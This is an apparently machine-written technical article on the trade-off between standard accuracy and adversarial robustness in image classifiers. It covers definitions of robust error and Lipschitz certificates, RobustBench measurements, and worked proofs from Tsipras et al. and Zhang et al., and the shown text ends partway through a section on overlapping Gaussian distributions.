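# The Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness in Classification

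## What accuracy, robustness and a Lipschitz bound mean

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Machine-learning systems learn such rules from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) recount in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that researchers first studied the problem in spam filtering and later found that image classifiers were just as easy to fool.

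Engineers can train a classifier to withstand small changes to its inputs, but it will usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Many people in the field think this drop in accuracy is unavoidable. It could come from the data, the family of classifiers available, the number of training examples, or the quantity that training minimises. Distinguishing these causes requires exact definitions, starting with what counts as a mistake.

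### Standard error and robust error

Write an input as a vector x of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say) and its correct label as y, and suppose that the pairs (x, y) come from some fixed distribution. With two labels, +1 and −1, the classifier can compute a single number f(x), its score, and answer +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The answer is right exactly when y·f(x) > 0, if a score of zero counts as a mistake. The standard error is the probability of a mistake on an unaltered input:

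S(f) = Pr[ y·f(x) ≤ 0 ]

Robust error brings in an adversary, who may add any change δ to the input as long as its size stays within a perturbation budget ε:

R(f) = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives y·f(x + δ) ≤ 0 ]

An input counts toward the robust error R(f) if at least one δ makes the classifier mislabel it. Standard accuracy is 1 − S(f), and robust accuracy is 1 − R(f).

The double bars stand for a measure of length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets the adversary shift every pixel by up to 0.03 at once. Shifting every pixel of a 1,000-pixel image by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.03 × √1000, or about 0.95. The same ε therefore allows very different changes under the two norms, and a robust error is hard to interpret without a stated norm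 and budget.

Robust error can never be lower than standard error, because the adversary may choose δ = 0, so every input the classifier already gets wrong counts in both. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call the difference the boundary error. It is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for the adversary to push them across.

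### Robustness is more than stability

Robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier either gets wrong already or can be made to get wrong by the adversary. It differs from the share of inputs on which the adversary can change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) calls this second share susceptibility. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong and the adversary can change its answer on 30, including 4 of those 10. The standard error is 10%, the susceptibility is 30% and the robust error is 36%, because the 4 inputs in both groups are counted only once. Robust error is small only if standard error and susceptibility are both small.

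A classifier can have zero susceptibility and still be inaccurate. If it always outputs +1, no adversary can change its output, whatever the budget. But if half of all inputs carry the label −1, its standard error and robust error are both 50%. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) point out in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that their training procedure favours constant functions when the user asks for protection over a large enough distance.

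Another ambiguity is which label counts as correct after the input is changed. The formula for R(f) holds y fixed, which is fair only while ε is too small to change the true label, for example from cat to dog. With a larger ε, even a classifier that labels every input correctly, including altered ones, makes robust errors. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three measures: agreement with the original label, agreement with the classifier's own earlier answer, and agreement with the true label of the altered input. Liu warns that conflating them leads to conclusions that look contradictory but aren't.

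### The Bayes classifier and the losses that stand in for error

Even with unlimited data, some mistakes may be unavoidable, because the same input can come with different labels. If 70% of the cases with a given x have the label +1, the best prediction is +1, which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at every x, and no classifier has a lower standard error on the data distribution. Liu distinguishes two reasons why a trained classifier can have a higher error than the Bayes classifier. The best classifier in the chosen family may be worse than the Bayes classifier, and training on a finite set may select a different member of the family from the best one.

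Practitioners train classifiers by minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function of the score, instead of the error rate. Two common surrogates are cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), and squared loss, (f(x) − y)². The error rate changes only when a prediction switches between right and wrong, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters. Zhang and colleagues also note that minimising it is NP-hard in general, even without an adversary.

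| y·f(x) | Mistake? | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | 1.31 | 4 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 1 | no | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 0.05 | 4 |

The last three rows are all correct answers, but their losses differ widely, and squared loss penalises a confident correct answer of 3 as heavily as the mistake in the first row. Surrogates still work well when training can choose any function. Zhang and colleagues require a property called classification calibration: wherever one label is more probable, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher average loss than the best score. A function that minimises such a loss over all functions then gives the same labels as the Bayes classifier. This guarantee may not hold when the choice of function is restricted. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that under a limit on steepness,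 the function with the lowest cross-entropy need not have the lowest error.

The terminology is also confusing. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), "standard error" means an average divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's. Minimising this divergence amounts to minimising cross-entropy. A model can have a high standard error in this sense and still get every label right.

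Adversarial training puts the adversary inside the surrogate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack. It starts near a training example and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss L, moving the point back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered examples. If L were 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average of the maximised loss would be exactly the robust error. For a general loss, *Ignition Phase* (2025) calls this average the adversarial risk.

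The inner search is not guaranteed to find the worst δ. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five examples from two image datasets and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This makes a much stronger attack of the same kind unlikely, though they don't rule out rare, isolated values of δ with much higher loss.

### Lipschitz constants and certificates

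A proof is available if the score cannot change too fast. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L·‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z.

The Lipschitz constant L caps a function's slope. As *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) loosely puts it, moving the input by ε moves the output by at most L times ε. A Lipschitz bound α is an upper limit that the designer sets on L during training.

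Suppose that f(x) is positive and f respects the bound α. A change δ can lower the score by at most α·‖δ‖, so

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − α·‖δ‖,

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < f(x)/α. The same argument works with the signs reversed when f(x) is negative. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/α, and this distance is a certified radius. It protects the answer, right or wrong. To bound the robust error one has to bring the label back in: if y·f(x) > αε, the classifier is right at x and stays right under every allowed change, so R(f) is at most Pr[ y·f(x) ≤ αε ].

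The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. For a differentiable score, it is the largest size of the gradient, which Hein and Andriushchenko show should be measured in ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and as the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget. The linear score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, for example, has a constant of 5 for ℓ2 and 7 for ℓ∞, so an input with a score of 3.5 has a certified radius of 0.7 in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ∞. These radii are exact because the score is linear, and lowering both coordinates by 0.5 brings it to zero.

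Only the ratio of the score to the Lipschitz constant matters. Multiplying f by ten multiplies every score and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so every label and radius stays the same. Béthune and colleagues use the same fact to turn any network into one with Lipschitz constant 1 and the same labels, by dividing its scores by its Lipschitz constant.

For most networks, the certificate understates robustness. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so practitioners multiply bounds for the separate layers, and the product can be far too large. For multiple classes, Tsuzuku and colleagues replace |f(x)| with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and they divide by √2 times the Lipschitz bound. In an ordinarily trained network, their bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The usual remedy, described in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable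 Robustness* (2023), is to control the constant during training and build the certificate into the loss.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because it measures the steepest slope anywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over each class and change sharply in between. Its Lipschitz constant would be enormous, but the classifier would still be robust if no inputs lay near the jump. A high constant therefore does not prove that a classifier is fragile, although a low constant together with large scores does prove that it is robust.

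### Optimality under a constraint

Lowering a loss while capping a slope is a constrained optimisation problem, and a single variable is enough to show how such problems behave. Choose a number w to minimise (w − 3)² subject to w ≤ c. The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

(w − 3)² + λ(w − c)

At the optimum these conditions hold:

- Stationarity: the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to w is zero, so 2(w − 3) + λ = 0.
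- Feasibility: w ≤ c and λ ≥ 0.
- Complementary slackness: λ(w − c) = 0, so either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero.

When c = 2, λ can't be zero, because stationarity would then give w = 3, which exceeds the limit. So λ is positive, and complementary slackness makes the constraint active, giving w = 2. Stationarity then gives λ = 2, and the objective is 1. Loosening the limit to 2.1 lowers the objective to 0.81. This drop of 0.19 is close to λ × 0.1 = 0.2. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in *Convex Optimization* that the multiplier is exactly this rate of improvement for very small changes in the limit, provided the optimal value varies smoothly with it.

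Now set c = 4. The unconstrained optimum w = 3 already satisfies the limit with room to spare, so λ = 0 and loosening the limit further gains nothing. (At c = 3 both alternatives hold at once: w sits on the limit and the multiplier is still zero.)

Complementary slackness has a short proof. Let p be the constrained optimum, attained at w*. In a well-behaved convex problem, the Lagrangian's minimum at the right λ is also p. At w* the Lagrangian equals p + λ(w* − c). This can't be below p, since p is the Lagrangian's minimum, and it can't be above p, since λ ≥ 0 and w* ≤ c. So λ(w* − c) must be zero.

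Here, "well-behaved" means that the objective and the constraints are convex and that some point satisfies the inequality constraints strictly, a requirement known as Slater's condition. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, proves that the KKT conditions are then both necessary and sufficient for optimality. Without Slater's condition, they can fail at the optimum. For example, if we minimise w subject to w² ≤ 0, the only permitted point is w = 0, where stationarity requires 1 + 2λ·0 = 0, and no λ satisfies this. Neural networks do not meet the convexity requirement, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

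### What would count as a trade-off

For a given data distribution, budget ε and set of classifiers, S* and R* are the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error that classifiers in the set can reach or approach. If the set contains every classifier, S* is the error of the Bayes classifier. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) calls the classifier with the lowest standard error the natural classifier and the one with the lowest robust error the robust classifier.

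Whether there is a trade-off depends on the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest attainable robust error for each permitted standard error. If the curve has already fallen to R* when the permitted standard error is barely above S*, there is essentially no trade-off. The natural and robust classifiers can differ even then. For example, if the natural classifier has a standard error of 5% and a robust error of 60%, and the robust classifier has 12% and 40%, a third classifier might still achieve 5% and 40%. Robust error can also exceed standard error without a trade-off, since this can happen even for a classifier that is the best possible on both.

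Accuracy and robustness trade off when, for some gap γ > 0, every classifier f in the set has S(f) ≥ S* + γ or R(f) ≥ R* + γ. This means that no classifier in the set comes close to both the lowest standard error, S*, and the lowest robust error, R*.

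## The belief that robustness costs accuracy, and the measurements behind it

The belief grew out of experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network with a standard accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 0.0% on attacked ones. The attack can change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 (8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm). The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, but its standard accuracy is lower, at 87.14%.

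Zhang and colleagues then trained the same architecture as Mądry's group, with an objective that puts an explicit weight on robustness. Their network reached a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points higher than that of Mądry's group, and a standard accuracy of 84.92%, two points lower. Defences that seemed to add robustness without reducing standard accuracy kept failing. Two methods from 2020 have standard accuracies of 93.79% and 91.03% on the leaderboard, but robust accuracies of 0.26% and 0.00%. After a few such failures, it was reasonable to suspect that any network with a high standard accuracy wasn't really robust.

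A comparison of ordinary networks also suggested a trade-off. Su and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, took 18 networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, and measured how far an attack had to move an image before each network mislabelled it. The distance fell linearly with the logarithm of the error rate, so each halving of the error reduced robustness by about the same amount. Architecture affected robustness more than size did, and among networks of similar design the deeper ones were slightly more robust in the ℓ∞ norm. All the networks were fragile because their designers had aimed only for accuracy, so the comparison couldn't show what happens when designers aim for both accuracy and robustness.

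Later authors treated such results as close to a law. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) cites the 18-network comparison to support a general principle named after the uncertainty principle in physics. By then, Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a data distribution on which accuracy and robustness provably conflict, which gave the belief theoretical support. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues called the trade-off "inherent" and put the usual loss of standard accuracy at more than 10 points for methods that use no extra data.

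### How large the gap is now

RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and some only its outputs. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack is a harder test than almost all the evaluations that defenders originally published. It can still miss the worst change to an input, so the robust accuracies it measures are upper limits on the true values.

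In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry had a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The estimated loss of standard accuracy depends on the baseline. The entry's standard accuracy was 1.1 points lower than that of the ordinary network on the same leaderboard. Bunzel (2026) collected ordinary baselines for 186 robust models in *VanillaBench* and gives 96.0% for that ordinary network's architecture, which makes the loss 2.3 points. The best ordinary classifier of any kind has 99.50%, which makes the loss 5.8 points.

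None of these comparisons is quite right. The robust network is much larger than the leaderboard's ordinary one, and its designers trained it on 300 million generated images as well as the real ones. A better comparison would use an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same images, but Bunzel found no published accuracy for any ordinary network of that size.

Averages over all 186 models give larger gaps. The figures below are percentage points of standard accuracy lost.

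| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | The same, for the ten most robust | Mean gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel had an accuracy for exactly the same architecture. It is the fairest of the three comparisons, though the ordinary accuracies come from many publications with different training recipes. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is a much weaker threat than the ℓ∞ budget above it, because shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

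On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's tables has a standard accuracy of 78.80%, compared with 91.00% for the best ordinary classifier. Its robust accuracy is 62.12% at a budget of 4/255. That robust figure may be too high. The model uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training, and stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 cut the robust accuracy of two MeanSparse entries from 75.28% to 73.10% and from 72.08% to 68.94%. The leading CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has a standard accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

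The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has outliers in both directions. A small five-layer network that is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images has a standard accuracy of only 44.73%. Two other entries beat the leaderboard's ordinary network on standard accuracy. One has 95.23% standard accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy, and the other has 95.19% and 69.71%. Both mix the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one.

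### What has narrowed it

WideResNet-70-16 is a large image network that several groups have adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with different training data. Its entries on RobustBench show how much the data matter:

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and extra images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
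| CIFAR-10 and 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Both 2020 results come from the same paper, so the extra images are the most likely reason for the gain of 5.8 points in standard accuracy and 8.7 in robust accuracy. The quality of generated images seems to matter more than their number, since 50 million images from the better generator helped more than 100 million from the older one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports that image quality has a significant effect on robustness.

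Larger networks also improve both standard and robust accuracy. With the same 100 million generated images, moving from an 18-layer network to WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 58.50% to 66.10%, but standard accuracy only from 87.35% to 88.74%. Without generated images, the two gains were closer in size. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied plain adversarial training to ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, and to the larger WideResNet-28-10. The larger network had higher standard accuracy (87.49% versus 82.92%) and higher robust accuracy (50.96% versus 46.74%).

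*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) points to larger networks as one source of recent progress on ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that minor design changes also had a significant effect on robustness, most notably a change to the first layers, which take in the image.

In Bunzel's tables, the mean standard accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, and their gap to the best ordinary model shrank from 25 percentage points to under 14. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 12.4 points to 8.1.

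Scaling may not close the gap completely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarises experiments in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the network and the dataset but levels off near 90%. That plateau must be a projection, because the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 73.71%. It occurs partly because some altered images fool people too.

### Raising accuracy and tracking robustness

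Two groups have recently come at the question from the other side, by pushing standard accuracy up and tracking what happens to robustness.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took an image network already trained on 14 million photographs and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. They tried seven fine-tuning methods on five datasets and attacked the network at intervals during training, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, which has 256 classes of objects, standard accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for most of the methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

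How much robustness fell depended on the task and the method. On CIFAR-10, robustness stayed fairly stable over the last two points of accuracy, but on datasets of bird species and dog breeds it dropped sharply over the last ten. Also on CIFAR-10, adjusting only the network's bias terms, a tiny fraction of its parameters, gave much better combinations of accuracy and robustness than adjusting every parameter. The pattern was specific to adversarial robustness. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches instead of photographs, mostly rose along with standard accuracy.

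Li and colleagues think that networks gain their last few points of accuracy from features that predict the label but are easy to disturb. That's plausible, but they tracked accuracies and didn't measure the features. They also didn't train for robustness, so the results show only what ordinary fine-tuning produces. A network with the same standard accuracy and far better robustness could still exist.

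In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels between the real ones. In the main experiment, only one pixel in 25 was real. The standard accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, and they report that robustness fell. Their figures hardly support this, because the network trained on normal images already had a robust accuracy of only 0.01% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0.00% for the one trained on enlarged images.

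Bai and colleagues then reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after each attack. Robust accuracy rose to 86.25%, and they concluded that almost all of the fragility lay in the inserted pixels. But the attack in this test didn't account for the reset, so it chose changes to the real pixels that were meant to work together with changes the reset would erase. An informed attacker would search over the real pixels alone, the kind of attack that left the ordinary network with 0.01%. When Bai and colleagues enlarged the images only twofold in each direction, robust accuracy was 0.00% even with the reset.

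### Training methods that promise both

Researchers also keep proposing training methods that narrow the gap without extra data. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that changing the strength of the attack on training examples close to the decision boundary hardly affected the network's final robustness but did affect its standard accuracy. Some of the usual loss in accuracy therefore came with almost no gain in robustness.

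Their method therefore uses weaker attacks near the boundary. It also adds a loss term that encourages the network's output on a blend of two altered versions of an image to match the blend of its outputs on the unaltered versions. On ResNet-18, the method raised standard accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. On WideResNet-28-10, the gains were 0.05 and 0.8 points. They also collected results for 11 rival methods on a similar 18-layer network. The most robust of these had a robust accuracy of 50.75% and a standard accuracy of 82.27%. On these numbers, years of work on the training objective have improved results less than the extra images did for WideResNet-70-16.

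Wang, Liu and colleagues claim a much larger improvement. They give the network a duplicate "dummy" of every class, where it can put altered images that are hard to fit into the original class. After the network has answered, a separate step merges each dummy with its original. They report increases from the same 82.92% to 88.81% and from the same 46.74% to 58.61%.

The result depends heavily on how the attack treats the merging step. If an attack pushes a cat image from "cat" into "dummy cat", the merged answer is still "cat", so an attack that ignores the merging can stop without having caused an error. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw a related problem in a simpler version that kept unaltered and altered images strictly apart. That version looked very robust against the attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack. The final version does much better under AutoAttack, but they keep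 the merging step outside the part of the system that an attacker can differentiate, and count this as additional protection. An attack aimed at the merged answer is needed to confirm the 58.61%.

### Four explanations for one gap

Suppose that a robust network makes seven more mistakes per hundred unaltered images than an ordinary one. There are at least four possible culprits:

- The data: the trade-off exists even among all possible classifiers, so better training can't help.
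- The family of classifiers: some classifier does well on both, but no network of the chosen design does.
- The sample: a suitable network of that design exists, but the training set is too small to pick it out.
- The training method: the training set would be enough, but the loss or the optimiser leads to a different network.

The gap is a single number, the difference between the standard errors of two trained networks, and any of these could produce it. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and the mean gap between networks of the same architecture is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, against 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The gap may be larger because the finer classes lie closer together, because each class has only a tenth as many training images, or because finer distinctions need a larger network.

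Wang, Liu and colleagues' argument against the training objective has the same weakness. They trained ResNet-18 with four methods and found that, for more than 80% of test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. They infer that the fault lies in a requirement all four methods share, that an altered image keep its original label. But the networks also shared an architecture, a training set and a data distribution, any of which might explain why their results agreed.

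Between 2020 and 2023, WideResNet-70-16 gained about eight points of standard accuracy and more than 13 points of robust accuracy on the same test. Such improvements are more informative than accuracy gaps because they show that the same family of classifiers always contained one that was better on both measures. Neither the data distribution nor the family can explain the eight points of standard accuracy missing in 2020, which leaves the training sample and the training method.

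Generated images make it harder to tell whether a gain comes from more data or from better use of existing data. RobustBench doesn't count them as extra data, and a generator can learn from the original training set alone. In that case no new photographs are added, and the gain looks more like better use of the old ones.

Closing the gap in standard accuracy wouldn't settle whether robustness requires a loss of accuracy either. The top CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard is within about a point of the ordinary network's standard accuracy, but its robust error is still at least 26%, and nobody knows how low robust error can go. If the limit is near 10%, as the projected plateau suggests, removing the remaining 16 points might reduce accuracy greatly or not at all. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows that such a loss can be unavoidable. Yang and colleagues, who measured how far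 apart the classes lie in real image datasets, argue that those datasets don't require one.

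## Data that force a choice between accuracy and robustness

Some data distributions make the trade-off unavoidable for classifiers of every kind, however much data their designers have.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known example comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

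- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number. Given the label, all the features are independent.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the sign of this average has a standard accuracy of almost 100%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has a standard accuracy of 95%.

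An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can subtract 0.2 from every weak feature when y = +1 and add 0.2 when y = −1, which moves their mean from 0.1y to −0.1y. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label. The adversary can't change the sign of x₁ with this budget, because x₁ is always 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ε is at least 2η and p is at least ½, every classifier f satisfies

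1 − R(f) ≤ S(f) · p/(1 − p).

In words, a classifier with a low standard error must also have a low robust accuracy. To prove it, consider one particular adversary, who shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label and leaves x₁ alone. On unaltered inputs the weak features follow the distribution of the correct label, and on attacked inputs they follow the distribution of the wrong one. The first feature may agree or disagree with them:

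| | Share of unaltered inputs | Share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ agrees with the weak features | p | 1 − p |
| x₁ disagrees with the weak features | 1 − p | p |

Let a be the probability that the classifier answers against the weak features when x₁ agrees with them, and let b be the probability that it does so when x₁ disagrees with them. Each probability is the same for attacked and unaltered inputs, because both kinds of input have the same distribution within each row of the table.

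On an unaltered input, answering against the weak features is a mistake, so

S(f) = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

On an attacked input, answering against them is the only way to be right, so the accuracy against this adversary is

(1 − p)·a + p·b.

The b term in the second expression is p/(1 − p) times the b term in the first. The a term in the second is (1 − p)/p times the a term in the first, and this factor is no more than p/(1 − p) when p is at least ½. The accuracy against this adversary is therefore at most S(f)·p/(1 − p). Robust accuracy can't be higher than that, because it requires correct classification under every allowed change, including this one.

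With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with a standard accuracy of 99% therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with a standard accuracy of 96% has a robust accuracy of at most 76%. The classifier that uses only x₁ has a standard accuracy of 95% and, for any budget below 1, a robust accuracy of 95%, the most the bound allows. No classifier has a higher robust accuracy. If its standard accuracy is above 95%, the bound keeps its robust accuracy below 95%, and otherwise its robust accuracy can't exceed its standard accuracy. The highest standard accuracy is almost 100% and the highest robust accuracy is 95%, but the bound implies that every classifier is at least 4.7 percentage points below the highest value on at least one of these measures.

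The trade-off theorem applies to any classifier, although the classifier that averages the weak features is linear. The proof depends on the classifier only through the probabilities a and b, so a deep network trained on unlimited data is subject to the same bound. The second theorem in the same paper concerns linear support vector machines. It shows that ordinary training produces a machine with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces one with accuracy p on both.

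### How large the budget has to be

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the bound doesn't hold when ε < 2η. A small change to the example shows that it can fail abruptly.

Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of the average of the weak features when the magnitude of that average exceeds 0.075, and otherwise uses x₁. On unaltered inputs, the average is nearly always large enough and has the right sign, so the standard accuracy is 99.97%. With a budget of 0.15, the adversary can move the average from about 0.1y to about −0.05y. The magnitude is then usually below the threshold, so the classifier uses x₁. Its robust accuracy is 94.4%, and no classifier could exceed 95%, because a budget of 0.1 is enough to remove all the information from the weak features.

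The trade-off has therefore almost disappeared at a budget of 0.15. At 0.2, the adversary can move the average to about −0.1y, which is far enough from zero for the classifier to rely on it, and robust accuracy falls to 0.6%. By the theorem, no classifier with a standard accuracy of 99.97% can do better. To force a choice in this example, the adversary must be able to create convincing evidence for the wrong label, because weakening the evidence for the right one isn't enough.

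Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the pixels most correlated with the label, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. So linear classifiers seem to use weak features much as the model predicts. But this doesn't show that handwritten digits force a choice between accuracy and robustness, since some other classifier might do well on both.

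People are an obvious counterexample to this trade-off, because they seem to recognise photographs accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the machines' extra accuracy comes from those features.

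Tsipras and colleagues also became more cautious about the wider claim. In the conference version of their paper (2019), they called the drop in accuracy an "inevitable consequence" of the different goals of accuracy and robustness. In the later version, they wrote only that it may be one. The later wording is the better summary because the theorem concerns one artificial distribution.

### Labels that alternate along a line

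Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example. They start by splitting the robust error into two parts,

R(f) = S(f) + B(f),

where B(f) is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right only until the adversary alters them. This holds for any classifier on any data, so it can't establish a trade-off. Both terms might be small at once. What their example adds is a distribution on which they can't be.

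Suppose x is drawn uniformly from the interval [0, 1]. The interval is divided into an even number of stretches of length ε (20 if ε = 0.05), labeled −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The Bayes classifier makes no standard errors on this data. But every point lies within ε of a stretch with the other label, so an adversary who can move x by up to ε can always change the classifier's answer.

| Classifier | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
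|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers +1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

No other classifier escapes the choice. Pair each point x in a negative stretch with the point x + ε in the positive stretch to its right. The adversary can move either point to the position of the other, so if the classifier gets both right on unaltered inputs, both are robust errors. If it gets only one right, there is one standard error and at least one robust error. If it gets both wrong, there are two of each. Every pair therefore contributes at least two errors in total, and averaging over the pairs gives

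S(f) + R(f) ≥ 1.

Robust accuracy can be no higher than standard error. This is the bound of Tsipras and colleagues with p = ½, where the first feature is useless. Each percentage point of robust accuracy requires at least one point of standard error, whereas at p = 0.95 one point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

The trade-off in this example also depends on the size of the budget. If we keep the 20 stretches of length 0.05 but reduce the budget to 0.01, the Bayes classifier is vulnerable only within 0.01 of one of the 19 boundaries, so its robust error is 19 × 0.02, or 38%. No classifier can do better. To see why, we can pair each point up to 0.02 to the left of a boundary with the point 0.02 to its right. The two points have different labels, and the adversary can move both to the spot halfway between them, where any answer is wrong for one of them. Each boundary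 therefore adds at least 0.02 to any classifier's robust error, and it adds exactly 0.02 to the Bayes classifier's. The Bayes classifier has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error, so there is no trade-off.

With the original budget, the adversary can change an input enough that the other label becomes correct. The robust error then counts the Bayes classifier's answer as an error even when it is correct for the altered input. The example is mathematically sound, but it is a poor model of an attack that leaves a photograph of a cat looking like a cat.

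### Two overlapping bell curves

In the two examples so far, accurate classifiers lose nearly all their robustness. In a milder and perhaps more realistic case, each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The two distributions overlap, so even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) solves the general version of this problem, with any number of features and any proportion of positives.

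Suppose 20% of the examples are positive, so negatives are four times as common. A positive example is e^(2x) times as likely as a negative one to have the value x. The Bayes classifier therefore predicts +1 when e^(2x) exceeds 4, or equivalently when x is above ½ ln 4, about 0.693.

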